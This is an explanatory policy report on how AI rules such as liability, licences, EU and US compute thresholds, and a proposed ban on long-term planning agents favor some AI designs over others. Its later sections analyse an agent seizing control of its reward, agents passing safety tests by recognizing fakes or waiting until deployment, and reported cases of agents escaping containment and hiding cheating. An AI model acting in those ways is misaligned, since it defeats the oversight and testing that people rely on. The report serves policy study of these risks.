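# Regulatory instruments that would favor particular AI architectures over others

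## What it means for a rule to favor one kind of AI design

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through licences, testing and reporting duties, liability for harm, and conditions on their own purchases. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 of them. Rules like these rarely cost every developer the same, partly because AI systems work in different ways. A duty to pay for whatever harm a system does is a modest expense for the maker of a program that answers questions about bank accounts, but it could ruin the maker of a program that moves money between accounts. The rule favors the first design even if its wording mentions neither, because making the second more expensive gives developers a reason to build less of it.

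"Architecture" has a broad meaning here. Engineers often use the word for the number and arrangement of a neural network's layers. In this report it covers the structure of the model, how developers train it, the tools they attach to it and the freedom they give it to act. The broader sense is useful because an agent's behavior depends on the model, its tools, its environment and its scaffold, as Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explains in a 2026 post on trustworthy agents. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop to run in, and attackers can exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured one.

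### Three kinds of design

An agentic system pursues goals by taking actions over many steps with little human direction. For example, if someone asks for a table for six on Friday, the system searches for restaurants, compares times, fills in the booking form and sends the invitations.

A non-agentic system answers, predicts or explains but takes no actions of its own. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives an example in *The Case for Scientist AI*. The user enters the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the system returns 0.05, its estimate of the probability. People then decide what, if anything, to do with that estimate.

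A verifiable design lets people, or a proof-checking program, confirm that a system meets a stated requirement. For example, if software learns to time the traffic lights at a junction, engineers want a proof that it will never show green to two crossing roads at once, however it changes the timings. The proof covers only that requirement, so software that kept every light red would pass.

The traffic-light software acts on the world all day, so a verifiable design can also be an agentic one. "Agentic" and "non-agentic" exclude each other, but the difference is one of degree. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) places agents on a spectrum, with risk rising as users give less input and developers write less of the code. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues break agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference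 for some outcomes over others) and intelligence. A weighing scale has few affordances because it can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. A chess engine is goal-directed because it favors winning over losing.

A person can turn a question-answering system into an agent without changing the model. They ask it what to do to reach a goal, carry out the answer, report what happened, and ask again. A scaffold can carry out the answers and report the results automatically. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, describes this method as a danger to guard against.

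An agent's autonomy can vary even when the model, tools and task stay fixed. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, imagine an agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents. The user asks it to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out. The paper keeps this request the same and varies the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. When the user is an operator, they plan the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarizes a report on request. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and carries out the research, stopping now and then for comments.

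Users make this kind of choice too, so the same product can run with different amounts of autonomy. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports figures on Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval roughly 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. These are one company's figures for one product, and programmers can test an agent's work more easily than most people can, so the pattern may not carry over to law or medicine.

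A regulator therefore cannot infer a system's autonomy from its test scores. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes one scale for what an agent can do and another for what an organization allows it to do, where the first informs the second but does not determine it. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks.

### Why some researchers want law to take sides

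Bengio and colleagues ask policymakers, researchers and developers to favor non-agentic AI. Developers train today's models to imitate people and then reward them for results or approval. Bengio and colleagues worry that both steps can produce goals that nobody chose. They fear self-preservation most, because staying switched on helps with almost any other goal.

Their alternative, "Scientist AI", estimates how likely statements are to be true. Fornasiere and colleagues describe two features meant to keep goals out of it. First, the training data separate facts from claims, so the system learns that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth, not that it does. Second, training never rewards a prediction for what happens after its release, so it does not encourage predictions that steer events. The system could help scientists directly. It could also serve as a guardrail, estimating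 the harm that an agent's proposed action would do and blocking the action if the risk is too high.

The case has become more formal since 2025. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical argument that, under stated assumptions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The argument covers hidden goals inside the predictor, but not deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or the safety of any larger agent built on top of it.

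*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) sets a different boundary. It allows "Tool AI" to be extremely capable and even have some autonomy, as long as it does not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Aguirre would use liability law, among other measures, to push developers toward Tool AI.

Supporters of verifiable designs point to the weakness of testing. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues note that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. They propose systems with a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings), a safety specification (which effects are acceptable) and a verifier, which supplies a proof or a probability bound that people can audit. They cite bridge-building as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges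 built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison somewhat understates the difficulty for AI, since a bridge's loads are much easier to write down than "harm" is, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has an easy way to formalize harm in general.

Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2024) argue in *When Code Isn't Law* that officials cannot directly analyze or audit deep-learning systems for compliance with a rule. They conclude, in a passage that Curl and Rozenshtein quote, that regulation should prevent harm from unsafe architectures and should fund and reward safer ones.

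Others do not want the law to influence the choice of design. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that statutes on the most advanced AI regulate large developers rather than particular models or uses. Curl and Rozenshtein take no side, but their comparison of a model to an electric motor, whose safety depends on what someone connects it to, is useful to this camp. Anthropic argues that it is too early to mandate particular patterns of interaction, and that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, though its data on how people supervise Claude Code give the conclusion some support.

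AI designs also change faster than laws. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, introducing a 2026 interview with Bengio, notes that until recently the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI was that people want agents. Bengio now believes that the same predictor can become a capable agent and keep its safety guarantees. A law that rewarded Scientist AI in 2025 for not being an agent would have disfavored this extended version.

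### How a rule tilts the choice

Developers care about more than money, but a simple account gets a long way. Suppose a developer picks the design with the highest payoff:

payoff = value − compliance cost − expected liability

Expected liability depends on the legal standard. Under negligence, a developer pays only for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes the developer pay even when no one was careless.

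Now the developer has two options. An agent is worth 100 and causes expected harm of 30. An advisory system, which makes recommendations and leaves the user to act on them, is worth 80 and causes expected harm of 5. Expected harm is averaged over possible outcomes, so a 1% chance of a loss of 3,000 counts as 30. The table shows the payoffs, with a last column for an agent that is worth 200 and causes the same expected harm as the first.

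| Rule | Agent worth 100 | Advisory system worth 80 | Agent worth 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, with due care taken | 100 | 80 | 200 |
| Strict liability | 70 | 75 | 170 |
| Negligence, plus a licence costing 25 for agents alone | 75 | 80 | 175 |

Under negligence, the careful developer owes nothing for either product, so the agent is the better choice by 20. Strict liability and the licence both make the adviser the better choice. A rule changes the choice only when the extra burden it puts on the agent exceeds the agent's lead in value, and here either rule adds a burden of 25 against a lead of 20. Neither rule changes the choice once the agent is worth more than 105, so an agent worth 200 is the better choice in every row. If agents will be worth several times as much as advisers, modest rules probably won't change which design developers choose.

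The licence and strict liability have the same effect in the table only because of the numbers chosen. If better engineering cuts the agent's expected harm from 30 to 10, its payoff under strict liability rises to 90, which beats the advisory system's 75. Under the licence, the agent still pays 25, so its payoff stays at 75, below the advisory system's 80, even though the agent is now the better product when everyone's losses are counted.

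As Curl and Rozenshtein point out, liability deters poorly when the harm is larger than the defendant can pay for. If the agent's expected harm of 30 is really a 1% chance of a loss of 3,000, and the company has only 500 in assets, its expected liability is 5. Strict liability now leaves the agent ahead, 95 to 75. The licence fee, by contrast, is due whether or not the loss occurs.

The negligence row also depends on the assumption that a court looks only at how carefully the developer built the agent, and not at whether the developer should have built an adviser instead. A court that considered the alternative could find that building the agent was itself careless, since switching to the adviser gives up 20 in value and avoids 25 in harm. Curl and Rozenshtein count the meaning of "reasonable care" for AI among the difficult legal questions.

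### What brings a system under a rule

A trigger is the fact about a system, its use or its maker that brings it under a rule. Triggers come in five kinds.

| Kind of trigger | Example | Who tends to pay more |
|---|---|---|
| Resources used | Training compute: the total arithmetic used to train a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP) | Makers of large models, agentic or not |
| Internal structure | Whether a model writes out its reasoning as text | Makers of models with hidden reasoning |
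| Freedom to act | Whether a system can spend money without a person's approval | Makers of agents |
| Harm caused | An injury or a financial loss | Makers of systems whose errors take effect before anyone checks them |
| Who the maker is | The size of the company | Large companies, whatever they build |

Harm can be observed only after it happens. A regulator could in principle determine the other four before a system goes on sale, but the system's freedom to act may change afterward, as the Claude Code figures suggest.

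Developers can also redesign a product to avoid a rule's trigger. Suppose the licence in the example applies to any system that acts without a person approving each step, so the developer adds an approval button. Users find it tiresome, which lowers the agent's value from 100 to 90, but the agent no longer needs a licence and is still worth more than the adviser, at 80. The button makes people safer only if users read what they approve. Evidence from Claude Code is mixed. Experienced users approve more actions automatically, but Anthropic found that they also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

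Lawmakers can encourage this kind of redesign with a safe harbor, a condition that exempts developers who meet it from a stricter rule. If the example returns to strict liability but any agent with an approval button falls under negligence instead, the agent with the button yields 90, compared with 70 for the unmodified agent and 75 for the adviser. Aguirre proposes safe harbors for more limited and controllable systems.

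A rule may set either of two kinds of standard for the systems it covers. A design standard prescribes how developers build a system, for example by requiring every agent to ask before it pays. A performance standard sets the required result, such as keeping unauthorized payments below one in 100,000, and lets developers choose how to achieve it. Technology neutrality is the principle that law should not favor one technical means over another that does the same job. A neutral payments rule would treat an approval button and an automatic spending cap alike if they stopped unauthorized payments equally well. A performance standard can still favor some designs, because some may meet the limit cheaply and others may not be able to meet it.

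## Training-compute thresholds in the EU AI Act and American state laws

The European Union, California and New York all use training compute to decide which AI models get the most scrutiny. Their thresholds don't depend on whether a model only answers questions or also carries out tasks. They still favor some designs, because some ways of reaching a given level of performance need far less training compute than others.

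### Counting the arithmetic

Developers can work out training compute in two ways. One starts from the hardware: the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the share of that speed the chips actually reached, times the length of the run. The other starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is there because training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

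*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. This difference hardly matters when the thresholds are ten times apart.

The choice of which computation to include matters a good deal more. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned by playing against itself. Each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate and only about 10^11 FLOP to learn from, so a count that left out self-play would miss more than 99% of the total. The AI Act counts computation meant to improve a model before deployment, a definition that can be interpreted in different ways. Erben and colleagues propose to include by default any computation that updates the final model's parameters or generates training material that depends on the model's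 current state. That rule would include self-play but not the computation used to generate a standard dataset, which other developers could reuse.

Compute appeals to lawmakers partly because a developer can estimate it before a training run begins and knows it before release, whereas a model can't be tested until it has been trained. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check the figure without seeing the model. Compute also rises with spending, so the rules fall on companies that can afford them. Most importantly, it rises with capability, at least on average, since language models get steadily better at predicting text as developers add compute. Erben and colleagues caution that the link is much weaker for any individual task.

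### The figures in force

The table lists the main thresholds. Several of the American ones appear in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025).

| Rule | Training compute above | Other conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP (indicative) | Generates language, or images or video from text | In force |
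| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Must be a general-purpose model | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Fuller duties for developers with revenue above $500 million a year | In force |

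The lower EU figure, which the website Tech Jack Solutions summarizes as 10^23 FLOP plus the ability to generate language, only determines whether a model counts as general-purpose. A model that reaches the higher figure is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will, and may argue at the same time that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model itself, and a provider that objects must wait six months and bring new evidence.

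The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act postponed many duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit assessment, to December 2027 or later, but the National Law Review reports that the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. The compute threshold also stayed the same. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, and its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

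California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, both start from 10^26 operations of training compute. SB 53 also takes revenue into account, so a small company has lighter transparency duties than a giant with the same model. 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a legal commentary in Chinese, notes that retraining adds to the compute total. It also reports that an Illinois act names development as a trigger, although the main disclosure duties in these state laws still begin at deployment. None of these laws forbids a large training run, whereas Aguirre's compute caps would.

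### Designs that get more from each counted FLOP

When the EU drafted its Act, developers used 90–99% of training compute for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Total training compute was then a fair guide to what a model could do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, argues in an analysis written with policy staff at Google DeepMind that this guide has been getting less reliable. Google builds models that these rules cover, though most of the analysis relies on public benchmark results.

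Regulators count the compute used for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, but this compute improves performance more per FLOP than further pre-training would. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o by adding training in step-by-step reasoning. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. The added training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, although o1 also ran for longer on each question, so training alone does not explain the gain. Reinforcement learning may not keep this advantage over pre-training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, notes that xAI used about 10^26 FLOP on it for Grok 4 without a clear jump in performance.

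Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher", saves even more compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that the student can need as little as a tenth of the compute of a comparable model trained from scratch. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Epoch AI reports that current policies typically count only the student's own training and ignore the teacher's, even though most of the student's knowledge comes from there. Pistillo and Villalobos propose either covering every student whose teacher is over the threshold or lowering the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU.

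The first remedy depends on knowing about the teacher model, which its developer might never release. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers an unreleased model. The commentary on 虎嗅网 treats the Act's exclusion of research and development before release as a structural gap. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models a company keeps in-house may still fall within the Act.

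Developers can also enlarge a model they have already trained instead of starting again, which by Pistillo and Villalobos's figures saves 20–76% of the compute. Or they can build a scaffold around the model without changing it. Claude Code, for example, makes a Claude model much better at programming with no additional training compute. The threshold therefore gives a developer no reason to prefer an adviser to an agent if both use the same model. It would also treat a predictor such as Scientist AI the same as an agent trained with equal compute, so the predictor's developer would get no regulatory benefit from leaving out goals.

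The EU's systemic-risk rule covers only general-purpose models, so a narrow model such as AlphaGo Zero would fall outside it at any size. The American executive order addressed one worrying kind of narrow model by setting a compute threshold for biology models a thousand times lower than its general one.

When a developer merges two separately trained models, their training compute may add up while their capabilities do not. Erben and colleagues warn that a compute threshold could discourage useful research on model merging.

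### The price of running a small model for longer

The largest gap in the thresholds is that none of them counts inference compute. A developer can substitute inference for some training by having a model write out long reasoning, or produce a thousand answers and keep the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that for most tasks, using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute substitutes for about a 100-fold increase in training compute, after which performance tends to level off. In mathematics and coding, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times more inference compute substitutes for a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

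A developer that wants the performance of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP but wants to stay under the EU's threshold of 10^25 could train a model with 10^24 FLOP and use more compute at inference. By Pistillo and Villalobos's rule of thumb, the smaller model would normally use about 10^11 FLOP per token it produces. Inference compute grows with the square root of training compute, so the larger model would use about 10^12. To match the larger model's performance, the smaller one has to use 1,000 times its normal amount, or 10^14 FLOP per token. (Pistillo and Villalobos give 10^15 in their own illustration, but three orders of magnitude above 10^11 is 10^14.) The table assumes answers of 1,000 tokens and a price of one dollar for 5 × 10^17 FLOP.

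| | Large model | Small model, run for longer |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^26 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Over the EU threshold | Yes | No |
| Cost of training | $200 million | $2 million |
| Compute per answer | 10^15 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP |
| Cost per answer | 0.2 cents | 20 cents |

The developer saves $198 million on training but pays an extra 19.8 cents per answer, so the saving is gone after a billion answers. A popular chatbot would reach that number quickly, so the trick makes little sense for a mass-market product. At a million answers, though, the extra cost is only about $200,000. If the small model needs just 100 times its normal inference, an answer costs 2 cents and the developer can give about 11 billion before the extra cost exceeds the saving.

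The limit on cost per query protects the public much better from cheap mass deployment of under-threshold models than from a few very expensive uses. Yet some of the worst misuse needs only a few answers, as in Ord's example of someone seeking information on chemical or biological weapons. The limit may or may not constrain agents. Caparelli Piochi observes in *The Inference Gap* that one agentic task may involve hundreds of model calls. This multiplies the bill, but a company may be willing to pay it if the task would otherwise take an employee a week.

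The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly a third of the EU threshold. By Caparelli Piochi's account, it matched the reported performance of o1.

In a report published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Ord thinks the effect on regulation depends on where developers use additional inference. In one scenario, they use it at deployment, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might use 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. Training compute would then become a worse guide to what people can do with the model. Ord's figure implies a larger gain from inference than Pistillo and Villalobos estimate for general tasks, and is closer to their estimate for mathematics and coding.

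In the other scenario, developers use inference compute inside the lab, letting a model reason at length, training a new model to give the same answers quickly, and repeating the process. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go this way, though Ord had seen no lab do it successfully with language models. This inference counts toward the threshold because it is part of training, and it could easily push a model over it. But on Ord's reading, the EU's duties begin only when the model goes on the market, so a company could have far better models than anyone outside knew about.

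### Too many models above the line

Some capable models fall below the threshold. A growing number of ordinary models exceed it, because the threshold is fixed while training compute for notable models has been growing four- to fivefold a year.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected the total compute available for AI, split it between training and other uses, and divided the training share among models of different sizes following past patterns. It forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 models above 10^26. Not all of these would fall under the AI Act, since some developers will not offer their models in Europe. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by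 2030.

The most recent detailed count, also from Epoch AI, lists 33 publicly known models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. The list stops in mid-2025, so the number at the end of 2026 is surely higher. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is fewer than one evaluator per model, which is not many for the close testing intended under the Act.

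### The case for keeping the threshold

Defenders of compute thresholds want them as a first filter, an easy way to choose which models to examine properly, and do not claim that compute measures danger. Erben and colleagues would target the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they recommend raising the EU figure to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests that this would help only for a while. A threshold defined relative to the largest training run to date would stay useful for longer. Their median forecast is that a threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

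Raising the threshold to keep pace with the largest training runs conflicts with targeting a particular ability, such as help with designing a pathogen. As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach that ability, so the threshold should fall over time. Erben and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and give priority to the regulator's limited capacity, which seems reasonable as long as regulators have another way to cover dangerous smaller models.

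In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact warrant it. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing each model's performance with its reported compute and investigating those that perform suspiciously well for their compute. A distilled model, or a small one that reasons at length, should stand out in that comparison. Their framework would also catch some distillation earlier, because it counts the compute used by a teacher model that supplies graded answers during the student's training. These measures are not automatic and require staff.

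Ord notes that the AI Act would allow regulators to switch from compute to tests of capability, while California's SB 53 would not. The same design could therefore escape SB 53 permanently, but the AI Act only until the Commission noticed it.

Ord also defends thresholds by arguing that large models benefit from extra inference too, so the most capable systems will probably still be those trained with a lot of compute. A small model run for longer may match last year's frontier but not this year's. This argument supports using thresholds to monitor the frontier more than it supports using them to keep a fixed level of capability from people who would misuse it.

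### Rules for inference and for scattered hardware

Pistillo and Villalobos would amend the trigger so that regulators convert a model's excess inference into the training compute it replaces, then add that to the model's actual training compute. In the example above, the small model would then count as 10^26 and lose its advantage. But users can choose how much inference to run long after a model's release, and hundreds of models are large enough for somebody to try running a lot of it. Ord considers a simpler version, with a lower threshold for models specially trained to use a lot of inference, but concedes that it would make the threshold less clear, when clarity is its main virtue.

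Caparelli Piochi would leave the threshold unchanged and add three duties. Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget that a user can set for one call, run their dangerous-capability tests at that budget, and keep logs of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to take inference compute into account, but its risk rules apply only to models already under the systemic-risk regime. Declared budgets would also do little to limit open-weight models, which anyone can download and run for as long as they like.

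*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), the widest survey of options, rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules at the inference stage. The technology underlying fifteen of them is already in commercial use at a major provider. However, the ratings hold when the company running the model cooperates and the user has modest skills, and Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

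A developer could also try to hide the training run. Rahman concludes that training spread across many small sites could escape rules that rely on spotting large data centers, and recommends whistleblower protections, chip tracking, forensic accounting and registration of smaller clusters. A hidden run still exceeds the threshold, so this is a problem of enforcement more than of where lawmakers set the threshold.

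### Have developers designed around the line?

There is no good public evidence that any developer has changed a design to stay under a threshold. Erben and colleagues write that thresholds inherently push developers toward compute-efficient methods, and Pistillo and Villalobos describe how developers could stay under them, but neither work documents an actual case.

The designs that the thresholds favor would be commercially attractive without them. According to Epoch AI, developers distill models because small ones are faster and cheaper to run. OpenAI's "mini" reasoning models are probably below 10^25 FLOP, but OpenAI sold them alongside larger models that are probably above it, so the company was hardly avoiding regulation. The duties are also small relative to the value of a leading model, so a developer that can spend $200 million on a training run will not usually accept a worse product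 to avoid evaluations and paperwork.

Epoch AI lists several models just above 10^25, including Inflection-2 at 1.0 × 10^25 and Mistral Large and Huawei's Pangu Ultra at about 1.1 × 10^25. If avoidance were common, one would expect models to bunch just below the threshold instead. Mistral is a French company subject to the Act, and by Epoch AI's estimate its next large model used about twice as much compute as Mistral Large. Some models fall slightly below the threshold, such as Meta's video generator Movie Gen, but nothing suggests that the law was the reason.

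This is weak evidence either way. Many developers no longer publish their training compute, and when Epoch AI infers it from benchmark scores, the estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to obscure a cluster of models at 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The list also ends about a year before the Commission could enforce the rule, so it covers only a period when exceeding the threshold had little consequence for developers.

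## The proposal to forbid capable long-term planning agents

The thresholds in force impose the same duties, mostly testing and paperwork, on an adviser and an agent that took the same amount of computation to train. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed a much stronger rule, which would depend on what developers train a system to do and would forbid them to build the most capable long-term planning agents. The article appeared in *Science*, and its five authors include Bengio and Stuart Russell, a co-author of *When Code Isn't Law*.

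They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to do more for a given goal over a long time horizon. The definition depends on how a system chooses plans, not on how freely it can act. A program that only printed ten-year business plans, ranked by expected profit, would meet it even though people would have to carry the plans out. A robot vacuum cleaner would not meet it, because it looks ahead a few minutes at most, even though it acts on the world all day. The definition doesn't specify how long a time horizon must be to count as long.

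The proposal exempts systems that only predict, systems that plan over short periods, and imitation learners, which developers train to do what a person would do. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Cohen and Hutter defend exempting imitators by arguing that no human has ever taken control of all humanity, so an imitator that did so would be imitating people very poorly. They ask regulators not to delay restrictions on planning agents by bundling them with burdens on safer algorithms.

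### Why an agent might keep people away from its reward

The argument starts from reinforcement learning, in which a developer designates some of an agent's inputs as reward and the agent learns to choose actions that bring more of it. If the reward is money, for example, the agent could learn to run an online shop at a profit. But people can withhold the reward, so an agent that maximizes it over a long period can either do the job well or seize control of the reward and stop anyone from interfering.

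Suppose honest work brings an agent 0.6 units of reward a day, out of a possible 1. Seizing control takes 30 days, during which the agent earns nothing, and succeeds with probability 0.9. Success brings 1 unit on every later day. Failure brings nothing, because people shut the agent down. Over a horizon of H days (more than 30), the expected rewards are:

honest work = 0.6 × H

seizing control = 0.9 × (H − 30)

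Seizing control becomes the better plan once the horizon, H, exceeds 90 days. Over 60 days, honest work yields 36 units and seizing control yields 27. Over a year, honest work yields 219 and seizing control about 302. If an attempt to seize control has only a 0.5 chance of success, honest work is better at any horizon. The danger arises only when a capable agent plans over a long horizon, which is why the ban covers only "sufficiently capable" planners.

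In a September 2024 interview on the podcast of the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, Cohen listed the assumptions behind a fuller version of this argument. The agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and it gathers information when doing so is worthwhile. It doesn't rule out in advance that tampering with its reward signal would bring high reward, and it can experiment with that signal without losing much. Cohen added that a successful agent would still face a small chance of interruption. Using more energy and resources would always reduce that chance a little further, and human extinction could follow as a side effect.

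The assumption about tampering is the easiest to doubt. *Existential risks from AI?* (2024), a blog post, objects that reinforcement in psychology only makes a response more likely next time, and that the learner need not value the reward at all. Cohen concedes in the interview that many people would refuse a machine that fed them pleasant experiences, and that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why. But Cohen expects capable reinforcement learners to differ, because an agent that is open-minded about what brings reward should collect more of it in a complicated world. The blog's objection has some force against agents that supposedly seek reward for its own sake, but less against the wider claim in the *Science* article, which covers any agent with a long-term goal, since people could get in the way of that goal too.

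### Why a passed test would prove little

A test meant to catch a dangerous agent has to offer it a chance to escape control. A real chance is dangerous because the agent may take it, and a fake one works only if the agent believes it is real. An agent that recognizes the fake has good reason to behave well until its developer releases it. Cohen expects fake tests to work on weaker agents, perhaps for years and through hundreds of papers, and then to fail on the first agents that recognize them. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, describes an even simpler way to pass, in which the agent behaves harmlessly until a set date, by which time it is already in use.

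In a speech at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, Bengio said that agents from leading companies had escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to evade detection and altered their answers to hide the cheating. This is a small-scale version of the behavior the 2024 article predicts. People discovered the cheating, so the incidents don't show that testing has already stopped working, but they make it harder to assume that a more capable agent would fail a test rather than cheat to pass it.

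The argument applies to tests of behavior. It does not rule out a proof, or reading an agent's aims from its internal workings, and Cohen says that governments should relax the ban once science can provide that confidence. Josh Joseph and Seán Boddy propose a version of the second idea, summarized by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025). Regulators would measure agency inside a language model and limit it according to the risk of each use.

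### Deciding what is too capable before anyone builds it

Testing a finished agent is itself dangerous, so the ban applies to development. A regulator has to judge an agent's capability before the agent exists. Under the rule in the *Science* article, which Osogami quotes, a system counts as dangerously capable if developers trained it "with enough resources to potentially exhibit those dangerous capabilities". In the interview, Cohen says experts might list the capabilities that an agent would need to escape human control and take over infrastructure, then estimate what resources and kind of training would produce them. The law would forbid long-term planners above that level.

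Osogami points out that training compute is the only specific measure the article offers, and the article gives no figure for it. Cohen didn't settle on one either, suggesting a threshold of 10 to the "20 something" FLOP and then "maybe 10 to the 30 something". A ban starting at 10^25 FLOP would probably cover most of the leading agents now on sale, while one starting at 10^30, which is 10,000 times California's threshold, would probably cover none.

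The regulator would also have to inspect the training plan. Suppose two companies each plan to use 3 × 10^26 FLOP, one to train a predictor of scientific results and the other to train an agent to maximize its profits over a simulated year. The EU's AI Act presumes that both models pose systemic risk if they are general-purpose. The proposed ban would let the first company proceed and might stop the second. To tell the two plans apart, officials would need to know what earns reward, over how long a period the reward counts, and how much of the training is imitation.

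A developer could hide how far ahead an agent is trained to plan. It could replace a reward for a year's profit with a reward for each day's decisions, using another model to score how much each decision will help the year's profit. Every reward would then arrive within a day, but the agent would still learn to serve the long-term goal. An official who checked only the length of the training tasks would miss that goal.

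Cohen and colleagues would add mandatory reporting and production controls to prevent unlawful development. Controls on chips alone can't favor one design, since the chips that train a predictor can also train a planner. Regulators would have to use the reports to tell the two apart, so developers who say they are building only predictors would have to report too.

### A language model of 2026, stage by stage

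A developer building a language model for coding agents first trains it to predict text. At this stage the model imitates the people who wrote the text, so it falls outside the definition however much compute the developer uses.

Next the developer rewards the model for finishing long tasks, such as repairing a large program over several days. The model learns to choose steps for what they contribute to a distant result. The definition most plausibly begins to apply at this stage. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes all leading language models as reinforcement-learning agents that developers keep close to a predictive base model. In the interview, Cohen also called chatbots reinforcement learners, but "just not very strong ones", because their strength came from imitating human text. He said this two years ago, and xAI's reinforcement learning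 for Grok 4 has since used enough compute to reach California's threshold by itself.

The developer can argue that several days is not a long horizon, and the definition doesn't settle the point. It can also argue that the model is still an imitator, because developers usually penalize a model for drifting from its predictive base model during reinforcement learning. The penalty uses KL divergence, which measures how strongly the tuned model's choices indicate that they came from it rather than the base model.

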